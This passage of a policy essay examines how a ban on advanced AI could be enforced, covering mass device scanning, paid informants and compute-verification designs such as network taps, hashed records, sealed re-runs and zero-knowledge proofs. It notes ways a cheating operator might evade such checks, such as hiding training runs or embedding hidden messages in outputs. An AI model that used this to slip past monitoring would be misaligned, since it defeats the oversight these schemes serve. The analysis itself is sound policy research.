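The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. At least a few people would want to destroy a city, and civilization might not survive them. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes devastation on that scale extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He argues that nobody should be confident this is false, though he doesn't claim to know it is true.

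This argument would justify near-total surveillance only under demanding conditions. The technology must let an individual or small group cause a catastrophe, and some people who could use it must be willing to cause one. Society must also have no adequate defense and no easier way to keep those people from getting the technology, such as controlling a rare ingredient. The police would then have to stop every attempt in advance, because punishing the culprit afterward would be useless.

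Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would analyze the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its economic output. At that price, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

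He concedes that such a system could strengthen a despotic government, and that even if it were built for emergencies, someone might switch it on for worse reasons. His cost estimate leaves out these risks, which would surely matter more than the price of the cameras.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticizes the school of thought Bostrom belongs to for recommending dangerous remedies. It argues that people who study human extinction have not properly counted the harm that exceptional measures could do. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's freedom tag, since a permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be a catastrophe of the kind he wants to prevent. The objection doesn't refute his argument where its conditions hold, but it means that a government claiming they hold should have to meet a very high standard of proof.

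AI does not meet the conditions today, because it requires scarce chips that governments can control. A dangerous model that anyone could train on a gaming card would come much closer to meeting them. Even then, surveillance would be necessary only if defenses failed. Plan A might have an advantage over MIRI's treaty, because a rogue system built at home would face much stronger systems in data centers. The treaty would have prevented anyone from building those stronger systems.

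### How Apple planned to scan phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Companies had long scanned photos on their own servers. Apple wanted to move the check to the customer's device, which it said would reveal less to the company. The system was supposed to work like this:

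1. Child-safety organizations would supply digital fingerprints of known images. Apple would use only fingerprints that at least two organizations, under different governments, had supplied.
2. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo on its way to iCloud. The software, NeuralHash, was designed to give the same result if someone had resized or compressed the picture.
3. The phone would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted copy of the list and attach an encrypted result to the upload. Neither the phone nor its owner would learn whether there had been a match.
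4. Apple would be able to open the results only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies of those photos and, if they were illegal, report the customer.

Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, 100 million innocent photos produced three false matches, and it set the threshold by assuming a more pessimistic rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have a one-in-ten chance of a single false match, so reaching the threshold of thirty by accident would be practically impossible. The claim was therefore plausible for accidental matches but less reassuring about deliberate ones. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced pairs of different images with the same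 fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a separate check on its servers would catch such tricks.

The most important objection, which applied however accurate the scanning was, came from *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). The paper, by fourteen security researchers, many of whom had also written *Keys Under Doormats*, argued that a scanner on a phone can search for anything on its list, and that the owner cannot tell what the list contains. A government could demand that Apple add a banned cartoon or a photograph of a protest. As with key escrow, people would have to trust a mechanism on their own device that served someone else's purposes.

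Apple promised to refuse such demands, and its rule about two organizations would have made it harder for one government to secretly add an image to the list. Neither protection would have helped much against a new law. Once the scanner was on every phone, a legislature could have ordered Apple to use a different list, and the company could no longer have said it had no way to comply.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. On the day it confirmed the decision, it announced optional encryption that would prevent the company from reading photos stored in iCloud. In 2023 it explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, essentially the argument its critics had made in 2021.

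### Scanning for AI would be harder

A government could use Apple's method to search for copies of a banned model, because model files can be fingerprinted just as photos can. But the owner could slightly alter the model's weights, and the software would then have to recognize the altered version without flagging related models that are legal.

A new training run has no fingerprint to match, because nobody has seen the result before. The software would have to judge from the computer's behavior whether its owner was training a forbidden model, rendering a film or simulating a protein, and it would make many more mistakes than Apple's system. At Apple's claimed error rate, about one of a billion accounts would be wrongly flagged every thousand years. If a training detector wrongly flagged one computer in 10,000 each year, the owners of 100,000 out of a billion computers would come under suspicion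 annually. Investigators could clear most of these owners only by looking at what they had been doing.

The detector would also be easy to repurpose, since software that recognizes AI training could probably be adapted to recognize file-sharing or the use of an encryption program. The people it is most important for a ban to stop could train AI on a computer without the scanner, at least as long as they could choose what software to run. To prevent that, governments would have to decide which programs people may install.

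### Europe's dispute over private messages

The European Union has come closer than Apple did to making such scanning compulsory. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse and adults' attempts to groom children. The proposal covered encrypted services, whose operators cannot read the messages they carry, so they would probably have had to scan on their customers' phones.

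The European Parliament objected, and its position of November 2023 would exempt end-to-end encrypted messages and allow scanning orders only where there was reason to suspect a person or group. National governments argued for three years before agreeing, in November 2025, on a version without compulsory scanning, which Germany had refused to support. Companies could go on scanning voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, which was due to expire on April 3, 2026, but the governments wanted to make it permanent. Parliament and the governments then had to negotiate a common text.

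The governments' version leaves compulsory scanning possible, since the Commission would later reconsider whether such orders have become necessary and technically feasible.

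## Paying informants to report illegal AI projects

Governments would have less reason to scan private computers if insiders reported illegal AI projects. MIRI's draft treaty relies partly on these insiders and would offer them protection and asylum. A hidden project needs engineers to write the training code, technicians to maintain the chips and someone to pay a very large electricity bill, and any of them could report it.

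A tip can replace a lot of monitoring. Suppose an electrician tells the police that a warehouse in Ohio holds 400 unregistered chips. The police can ask a judge for a warrant to search that warehouse without examining the power consumption of every other building in the county. But people who inform on their colleagues can do a great deal of harm, depending on what the government encourages them to report.

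### How likely someone is to talk

Suppose each of a project's n employees has probability p of reporting it at some point, and they all decide independently. The chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 employees and a 2% probability for each, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Employees | 0.1% each | 0.5% each | 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
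| 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

The result depends heavily on p, which is unknown for secret AI projects. Only employees who understand what the project is should count toward n, and managers could keep that number small by, for example, telling technicians that the chips are running a weather model. If only 20 of the 100 employees knew the truth, the chance of a tip would fall from 87% to 33%.

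Assuming that employees decide independently also overstates the chance of a tip, because the same things would influence everyone. A manager might hire only committed believers, or the local police might be protecting the project. Suppose that in half of all projects nobody would ever talk, while in the other half each employee has a 4% chance of talking. The average chance per employee is still 2%, but a project of 100 people has only a 49% chance of producing a tip. Employees might also keep quiet because each expects someone else to speak up.

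Insiders are probably least likely to report secret government projects, which are the ones a treaty would most need to find. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, described its secret weapons work to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

### Rewards for reporting smugglers

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report violations of American export controls, particularly the smuggling of AI chips. Foreigners could apply, so a warehouse worker in Malaysia might earn a reward for exposing the shell company that employs him. His information would have to be new to the government and come from his own knowledge or analysis. The main terms are:

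- The informant would receive between 10% and 30% of the fine that the government collected. People who reported together would share the money equally.
- The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open a formal investigation. It would have to update the informant at least every 90 days.
- Informants could report anonymously, for example through a lawyer, although the department could require a name before it paid anyone.
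- An employer could not punish an employee for reporting. Someone who lost her job could sue to get it back, with twice the pay she had missed and her legal costs.

A $10 million fine would therefore bring an informant between $1 million and $3 million. Company auditors and compliance staff generally could not claim a reward for what they learned in those jobs unless they had told their superiors and waited 120 days, or reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation.

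The promise of confidentiality has large exceptions. The department could give other federal agencies and foreign police forces information that identifies an informant if it considered this necessary to enforce the export rules. Foreign police would have to give whatever assurances of confidentiality the department thought appropriate. The Malaysian worker might worry about this if the smugglers had friends in the local police. In a public case, the accused might also have a right to learn who reported them.

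A government enforcing a ban on AI would need to change several of these terms. Sixty days is reasonable for a smuggling case, but a large cluster could finish an illegal training run in less than two weeks. Rewards based on fines also fail when no fine is collected. A shell company may have disappeared by the time investigators arrive, and a government is unlikely to fine its own secret project. A treaty organization could instead pay fixed rewards from its budget. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice program already does something similar, offering up to $10 million for information about certain foreign government hackers.

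The Senate passed the bill unanimously on May 20, 2026, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, a statement from Senator Mike Rounds's office. The bill went to the House the next day, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a page on the bill tracker Congress Docket. A House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April, according to a page with the same title on another tracker, WTFVote. Neither version appears to have passed the full House since. In December, Eastland named three chip measures that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, and this was not one of them. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

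### Protection without a reward

A reward can leave informants better off for reporting, while protection only tries to keep them from ending up worse off. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect informants but not reward them. It covers current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI violation" to federal officials, Congress or their own superiors. The term includes any breach of federal law connected with AI, as well as any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids what the company is doing.

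The second part of that definition addresses a problem that AI employees have complained about. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers are still legal. It describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the group behind Plan A, left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

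Under Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, no contract could take away an employee's right to protection. This matters because secrecy and severance agreements discourage people from going to the government, according to a statement from his office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the bill does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not have fully protected Kokotajlo's freedom to criticize OpenAI.

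Whistleblower protections also usually help an employee only after her employer has punished her, and only if she can show why it did. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the firing. She disputes this. A court would need to determine the managers' motives, and colleagues who saw the firing might decide to keep quiet.

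A reward could persuade some of these people to take the risk, but it would have to be large. An informant paid the chip bill's maximum rate of 30% would need a collected fine of about $6.7 million to match the $2 million that Kokotajlo stood to lose, or $20 million at the minimum rate.

Grassley's bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

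### What happened with securities fraud

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has paid informants under a 2010 law that resembles the chip bill. It also pays 10% to 30% of the money collected, though only in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives these figures for the year that ended in September 2025:

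- The commission received about 27,000 tips, of which about 12,000 came from just two people.
- It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each.
- It denied awards to 275 people.

The SEC does not publish the share of tips that lead to payment. It made one award for roughly every 560 tips, or every 310 if tips from the two prolific tipsters are excluded, which suggests that the share is well under 1%. This estimate is rough because one person can send several tips and most awards concern tips from earlier years. The commission granted awards to about 15% of the applicants whose claims it decided that year.

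Even a very useful informant may be paid nothing. One informant explained complicated transactions to the SEC's staff, identified important witnesses and documents, and saved investigators a lot of time. The SEC approved an award but paid no money, because it had not yet collected any from the offenders.

Awards had fallen sharply from the previous year, when the SEC paid more than $255 million, according to the National Law Review. Advocates for whistleblowers warn in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* that people will stop coming forward if the commission keeps denying awards. There is no sign of that yet. Excluding tips from the two prolific tipsters, the SEC received about 11,000 in fiscal 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and about 15,000 in 2025. But many of the people who sent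 them could not yet have known that awards would fall, so the warning may still prove right.

The SEC program shows that rewards can produce useful evidence about companies that have money to pay, but it gives much less reason to think that rewards would work inside a secret military laboratory.

### False and malicious reports

The SEC's figures do not measure how many tips are false. In fiscal 2025 the commission barred five people from the program for repeatedly making frivolous claims for awards, but a frivolous claim is different from a false accusation. The commission may also deny an award for an accurate tip because investigators already knew the information or never used it.

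False reports would probably make up a larger share of tips about illegal AI projects than of tips about fraud, because such projects would be much rarer than fraud. Suppose that 100,000 people work in or near AI research and that one in 500 wrongly reports a colleague each year. That would produce 200 false reports. If there were also five illegal projects and each led to one tip, about 98% of that year's reports would be false.

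Many of these reports would be honest mistakes. An engineer who sees an unfamiliar training job may not know that it has a permit. Other reports would come from rivals, dismissed employees or people with a private quarrel like Carol Anne Bond's.

The chip bill contains some sensible precautions against false reports. Informants would have to swear to their information under penalty of perjury to receive a reward, those who knowingly lied would lose their protection against retaliation, and the department could stop accepting reports from anyone who had repeatedly sent reports that were not credible. These measures should discourage people who lie for money. They would do less to deter someone who wants revenge, because he could report anonymously without claiming a reward or swearing to anything.

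American courts also provide some protection against anonymous accusations. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous caller's claim that a young man at a bus stop had a gun did not justify stopping and frisking him, because the police had no evidence that the caller was reliable. Officers who received an anonymous tip about a home laboratory would similarly need to check it before they could expect a warrant.

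But a false report can do harm even if no search follows. The chip bill sets no deadline for deleting reports the department finds not credible, and it does not require anyone to tell the people named in them. A researcher named in one might never find out why an agency kept asking her employers about her.

### Stasi informers

Historians usually put the number of unofficial informers working for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, at about 189,000 in 1989, roughly one for every 87 inhabitants. They reported on colleagues, neighbors and sometimes their families. At the same rate, the top AI companies would have about 57 informers among their roughly 5,000 technical staff.

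Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The long-term costs of government surveillance*, studied how the Stasi's use of informers affected people after Germany reunified in 1990. They could not simply compare places with many informers to places with few, because the Stasi might have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state or one another.

To get around this, they used the fact that some of the Stasi's district offices recruited more informers than others. They compared areas on opposite sides of district borders, which were probably similar in most other ways. They combined this with instrumental variables, a statistical method that here isolates the differences in informer numbers caused by the Stasi's organization rather than by local conditions.

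People in areas with more informers had less trust in other people and in institutions, and the difference persisted after reunification. They also had lower incomes, faced more unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. The researchers call the economic effects "substantial and long-lasting". Lichter and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021.

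This is better evidence than a simple comparison, though districts may also have differed in other policies that affected trust or income. The study also cannot separate the effect of being informed on from that of what the Stasi did with the information, which could include ending careers or imprisoning people. A program that rewarded people for reporting smuggled chips would be very unlikely to do comparable damage.

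The results are more relevant to a broad ban on research. AI researchers often improve a method by discussing half-finished ideas with people at other companies. If any of those people might report what they heard, many researchers would stop having these discussions, and they might still distrust one another after the ban ended.

### Operation TIPS

The United States considered a much milder network of civilian informants after the September 11 attacks. In 2002 the Bush administration announced Operation TIPS, the Terrorism Information and Prevention System. The administration planned to begin with a million workers in ten cities, including truck drivers, mail carriers and utility employees, who would report suspicious activity they noticed on the job.

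The workers were supposed to look for potential terrorism, but the government did not limit them to reporting a defined crime. A meter reader who saw a stack of Arabic books and a map of the subway would have had to decide whether that was suspicious. Many workers also had access to people's homes, which the police normally need a warrant to enter.

Critics on the left and right objected, and the Postal Service declined to take part. In August 2002 the Justice Department said it would leave out workers whose jobs took them into or near homes. But Congress stopped the program before it started, a year after the attacks, when the public was still very afraid of terrorism. Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, had put a prohibition into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, and it became law that November.

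### Which reports a government should encourage

An employee who tells the government that her company is training a model with 10²⁵ operations at an unregistered site is reporting a specific act. Officials can check the report by counting chips and examining the work, and they can close the case if she is wrong. If she reports instead that a colleague has become interested in efficient training methods and often has lunch with two former employees, officials may have nothing to check except the colleague's opinions and friendships. A government that pays for the second kind of report is much closer to running a network of informers, even if it calls them whistleblowers.

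The wording of the ban would largely determine which kind of report people sent in. If the ban defined illegal research as loosely as MIRI's draft does, a general reward for reporting violations would encourage people to watch what their colleagues read and talk about. The treaty's official interviews would add to the problem if interviewers asked researchers to name others with similar interests.

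Governments could reduce this danger by rewarding fewer kinds of reports than they protect. Broad protection does little harm to privacy, because it only stops employers from punishing people who have decided to speak, which is why Grassley's bill can reasonably cover dangers that are hard to define. Rewards give people a motive to look for violations, so a law should offer them only for crimes that officials can verify, such as hiding a cluster of chips or training a model above the legal limit. The law should also require officials to delete unfounded reports and forbid them to assign employees to watch particular colleagues.

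This would leave some illegal research undetected, especially work on algorithms that one person can do with a few chips. Supporters of a strict ban might consider that too dangerous, but a reward would probably catch few people who work alone, since they have no staff to report them, while encouraging everyone else in the field to report conversations.

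## Checking computations without reading them

Under a ban, most AI chips would be in registered data centers, and officials would need to find out what the chips were doing. They could read the data, but in some data centers that would expose chatbot users' conversations. Engineers are therefore designing checks that would reveal only whether the chips had done any banned training.

The prover is whoever runs the chips, and the verifier is whoever checks them. Under a treaty, the prover might be an American company and the verifier the Chinese government, which the company would not trust with its customers' data or its model's weights.

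### Taps, hashes and a sealed room

Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out one of the most complete designs. It gives the full version of the fingerprinting scheme that could keep foreign inspectors from reading users' requests under Plan A. MIRI hosts the paper, and Cankaya invites experts to point out its mistakes.

The fingerprints are hashes, which are short numbers that a public formula calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work backward from a hash to the data or find other data that fits it. A company that hands over a hash therefore commits itself to a record without showing it to anyone, and can't replace the record later without getting caught.

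Suppose a woman in Leeds asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast. The system would work like this:

1. A network tap copies her question and the answer as they pass through the cable, along with all the other traffic. It calculates hashes of the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The company keeps the original data. It also calculates the hashes itself, to make sure that the tap is not sending the verifier anything else.
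3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the company to produce the data behind them.
4. The company feeds that data into a sealed facility inside its own data center. The facility contains at least three sets of computers, one that the company trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
5. Each set checks the data against the hash and runs the computation again, to see whether the declared model really gives that answer to that question.
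6. Software then compares the work with the treaty's rules. If all three sets of computers agree, the facility releases a result in a form that both sides accepted beforehand. Normally this would be only a list of the hashes that had passed.

If the verifier happened to pick the woman's question, the computers would process her words but no inspector would see them. A precedent from nuclear inspections is CIVET, a system that analyzes radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

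The privacy protection is weakest when something goes wrong. If the company can't produce the data, it has failed the check. If the second run gives a different answer, someone may have cheated, or a cosmic ray may have changed one digit in a computer's memory. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing more and more until they know which happened, but leaves the details open. A harmless fault could therefore lead to people reading the woman's question.

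Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the parts for tapping every outside connection of a data center with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, even if traffic were a hundred times heavier than expected. xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost about 10,000 times as much. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading. But nobody has built the version that two hostile governments would need, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes its own design for one as conceptual.

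### How many records the verifier would need

The chance of catching a violation follows the same formula as the chance of a tip from an employee, with records in place of employees. If 0.1% of the records are violations, 5,000 random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. This assumes that checking a record always reveals a violation if there is one.

| Random checks | 1% are violations | 0.1% are violations | 0.01% are violations |
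|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | More than 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |
| 30,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 95% |

The formula is more reliable here than it is for employees, because the verifier can make sure that its choices are independent.

The number of checks does not depend on the total number of records, which is very good for privacy. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checked 5,000 of them, each request would have a 1 in 3.4 million chance of going into the sealed room. If someone sent 20 requests every day, the chance that the verifier would pick any of them in a year would be about 0.2%.

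Sampling works for large training runs because they occupy many chips for weeks and leave many records, but it is nearly useless for finding a single bad request. If one of those 17 billion requests was for help with a nerve agent, 5,000 random checks would almost certainly miss it. A government that wanted to catch the person who sent it would have to examine every request.

The protection also disappears if the verifier does not choose records at random. The draft lets the company label groups of hashes, for instance as chatbot answers or file downloads, so that the verifier can aim its challenges at one type. More detailed labels would let it single out one customer. The two sides could prevent this by choosing the sample together. Each would commit to a secret number by sending its hash, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them to decide which records to check. Cankaya and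 colleagues already use such a "coin-flip protocol" in another part of the tap.

### Why training looks different from answering questions

A finished model does not change when it answers a question, so the sealed room can reproduce the answer with only the model, which is the same for every customer, and the customer's request. Even a huge request of a million tokens, which are short words or parts of words, is only about two megabytes.

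Each step of training starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the sealed room would need all the training data to reproduce the final model. A trillion tokens would take up about two terabytes, a million times as much as the huge request. The room could start from a half-trained model instead, but it would need a copy of that model and the extra numbers that the training method keeps for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, these come to roughly ten terabytes.

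A verifier could therefore demand that everything leaving a group of chips be reproducible from an approved model, a few megabytes of input and a limited amount of computation. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checks based on a property of this kind. It argues that ordinary use of a model naturally has the property and that frontier training cannot have it, even with a method designed to pass the test. The verifier would learn that the work had the property but not what the work was. A small training run needs less data and might stay within the limits. This kind of check therefore probably suits a ban on frontier models better than it suits MIRI's treaty, which would also restrict modest improvements to existing models.

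The taps would have to surround fairly small groups of chips. Cankaya suggests a few hundred, enough to run a large model. A frontier training run would need many such groups to exchange enormous amounts of data, which the taps would detect. A data center with a license to train is harder to check, because the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the traffic inside it. Companies could not store all that traffic, so the taps would have to take random samples.

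How close is any of this to working? *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three achievements, at least one of which its author would want before feeling confident:

- The verifier can account for more than 95% of the chips' computation.
- The verifier can wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secret training run keeps losing its progress.
- Re-running the work leaves almost no room for hidden messages in the output, less than 0.01% of its capacity.

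The author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of them. Wiping looks particularly far off, since Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes to wipe a group's working memory and hours to wipe its built-in drives.

### Getting exactly the same answer twice

It is hard to check a computation by re-running it, because AI chips often give slightly different results for the same request. They round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and occasionally the model then picks a different word. Comparing hashes shows only whether two results are identical, so an honest company could fail the check.

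*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) demonstrated a solution for one fairly small model, with about four billion weights. Software imitated the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip and reproduced the model's outputs exactly, without using the same chips. The operator did not have to switch to slower settings, but had to avoid certain operations and record the conditions of the original run, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip was handling together. Only the number of those requests is needed, not their content, so the sealed room would not need the questions of other customers whom the verifier had not picked.

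A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of the MIRI draft, thinks the draft greatly underestimates how hard it is to repeat computations exactly. Every piece of software in the data center has to behave predictably, but some of it belongs to other companies, and any update can break exact repetition. The commenter calls repeating one model's answers a proof of concept and writes that permanently repeating everything a fleet of chips does would mean re-engineering all of the software. This seems right about training, which involves many more components, but there is some evidence against it for chatbots. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large commercial model repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

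### Other ways to check

The alternatives differ mostly in whom the verifier has to trust.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What it has to trust | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and re-runs | Hashes, and whether each sample passed | Its own computers, and guards who make sure that no cable avoids the taps | A design, with some parts tested | Taps on outside connections, about 0.01% of the data center; inside it, 0.2–1.5% |
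| Training snapshots | Whether the declared training produced the model | The snapshots, and the computers that repeat the training | Research; exact repetition is still difficult | Storage, plus repeating parts of the run |
| On-chip reporting | Which software a chip is running | The chipmaker | On sale, but weak against people who can touch the machine | Low if the chip already has the feature |
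| Power sensors | How busy the chips are, and perhaps whether they are training | The sensors, and that nobody is disguising the pattern | Early demonstration | Probably low |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That an agreed statement is true, and usually the model's general design | The mathematics and the software | Works on models of moderate size | About 13 minutes of one chip's time per check |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training through snapshots. Chips would occasionally save a hash of the model weights in their memory, and the developer would keep copies of the model from different stages of training, together with the data used in between. Inspectors would read the hashes from a sample of chips, ask which training run had produced them, and repeat part of that run to see whether one snapshot led to the next. The copies would be extremely valuable to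 a thief, and the data could include medical records or private messages.

Later work tries to make this practical. Because exact repetition is hard on fast modern systems, *OVIG* (2026) compares the adjustments that each step makes to the model's weights and tolerates the small differences that arise even without cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a scheme for customers who pay a company to adapt or run a model, repeats only the part of the model that the customer selects. But a declared run that repeats correctly could still be a cover story. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests extra conditions to rule this out, such as a provably random order for the training data, but says it is unclear which conditions would be enough.

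On-chip reporting is the closest to ordinary commercial use. A chip measures the software it is running and signs a statement, which the verifier can check without seeing any data. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) uses this to let a customer confirm that her answer came from the model she asked for rather than a cheaper one. But she has to trust the chip's hardware and built-in software. For a similar system, *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists Intel's processors, Nvidia's chips and an Intel checking service among what users must trust.

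Ordinary customers may trust Intel and Nvidia, but the Chinese government will not. *C8s* (2026) reports that recent attacks have shown these protections can fail against someone with physical access to a running machine. A company breaking a treaty in its own data center would have that access at all times. Cankaya recommends giving up on building chips that both governments would trust, because arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build shared electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

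Power sensors collect the least content. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used an AI model to judge, from readings of power, temperature, memory and chip activity, whether chips were being used for training and how large a model they were running. Cankaya reports no accuracy figure. Several of these readings would come from the operator's own machines, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that power consumption alone would expose a state trying to cheat. Sensors might therefore be most useful for deciding when to use a stronger check.

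Zero-knowledge proofs would be the best method for privacy if they took less computation. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. A company could prove that an approved model had produced a particular answer without showing anyone the question, the answer or the weights. No sealed room would be necessary, but the taps would still be needed to check that the company had declared all its work.

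Generating a proof takes far longer than running the computation it verifies. An early system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with only 81 million weights. A newer one, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to handle 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights. The same chip could do the original computation in under a second. But the burden is smaller if only a sample of computations needs proofs. At zkLLM's speed, 47 A100s could produce 5,000 proofs in a day. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long, which would raise the total to about 465 chips, or roughly 0.2% of a fleet of 200,000. Nobody has tested the method on models of that size.

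The proofs use whole numbers and don't reproduce a chip's rounding exactly, so their results don't yet match the recorded answer digit for digit. Most also still require the company to publish the general design of its model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends such proofs to further training of an existing model, which would let a developer prove that it had used only permitted data.

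### Records that a company could not delete

All these re-runs and proofs need the original data, so they conflict with the zero data retention that Plan A promises for some services. If the woman in Leeds asked the company to delete her question and it did, the company could not answer a challenge about that question, and the verifier could not tell whether the company had followed her request or destroyed evidence.

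Companies could afford to keep all their chatbot traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data center with 100,000 chips would send out at most 1,260 petabytes of it a year. Hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. Cankaya expects that companies could technically keep the traffic forever, though the law would vary from place to place, and European courts have been strict about blanket data retention.

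The verifier could reduce the conflict by drawing its sample every evening. The company would keep the 5,000 sampled records and delete the rest, so it would never hold more than about a day of most people's conversations. The company would still retain some data, but this would be far better than keeping records for a year.

Deleting the records would weaken deterrence. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to examine old records with newer software, so that a cheat has to worry about detection methods not yet invented. The company could preserve some of that deterrent by keeping the samples, which would add up to 1.8 million records a year. This is probably enough for a ban on training, since a large run lasts for weeks and the verifier would get a new chance to find it every day. A request for help with a weapon is over in seconds, and deleting the record of it would lose the evidence for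 good. Keeping everything for years would therefore be much easier to justify for policing what people ask than for stopping superintelligence.

The hashes would be kept longer than the conversations, and hashing does not protect short texts, because someone can hash many likely phrases and look for a match. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a single specialized chip could identify any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend hashing longer pieces, which prevents this guessing. However, a government that already had a leaked document might still be able to confirm that a certain company's chatbot wrote it, unless the hashed data also included details the government did not know, such as exact times.

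### Changing the question

The sealed room would run whatever software the two sides installed. Cankaya considers this a strength and requires that the screening can adapt to new rules without new hardware. The draft's sample rules already cover much more than training. They include a blacklist of uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, and enforcing it means judging what conversations are about. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of a similar system, describes an auditing computer that "can do any analysis it wants" on the sampled records, such as searching for bomb-making instructions.

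A government could therefore use the same taps to check whether anyone had asked about a protest, and if so, who, instead of whether a computation was training. Random sampling would be a poor way to find one dissident, but the government could search everything the company had stored, because searching for a phrase takes much less computation than re-running a model. Most of those 1,260 petabytes are packaging around each token. The tokens themselves take about four bytes each, so a day's answers from 100,000 chips would take up around 70 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives.

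Better AI improves analysis, which helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer more about everything else, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out.

As a partial safeguard, the computers in the draft could refuse any software that the prover and the verifier had not both signed, so China could not secretly add a question about American users. Zero-knowledge proofs would make changes even harder, because the company would have to produce a new kind of proof for each new question. Neither safeguard would prevent a change that both sides wanted.

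### Protection from the other government

An article in Lawfare explains that these methods are attractive for a treaty because one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result. Each country can therefore check the other without giving up its secrets. But as with managed access during inspections, the people whose conversations are at stake would have no say.

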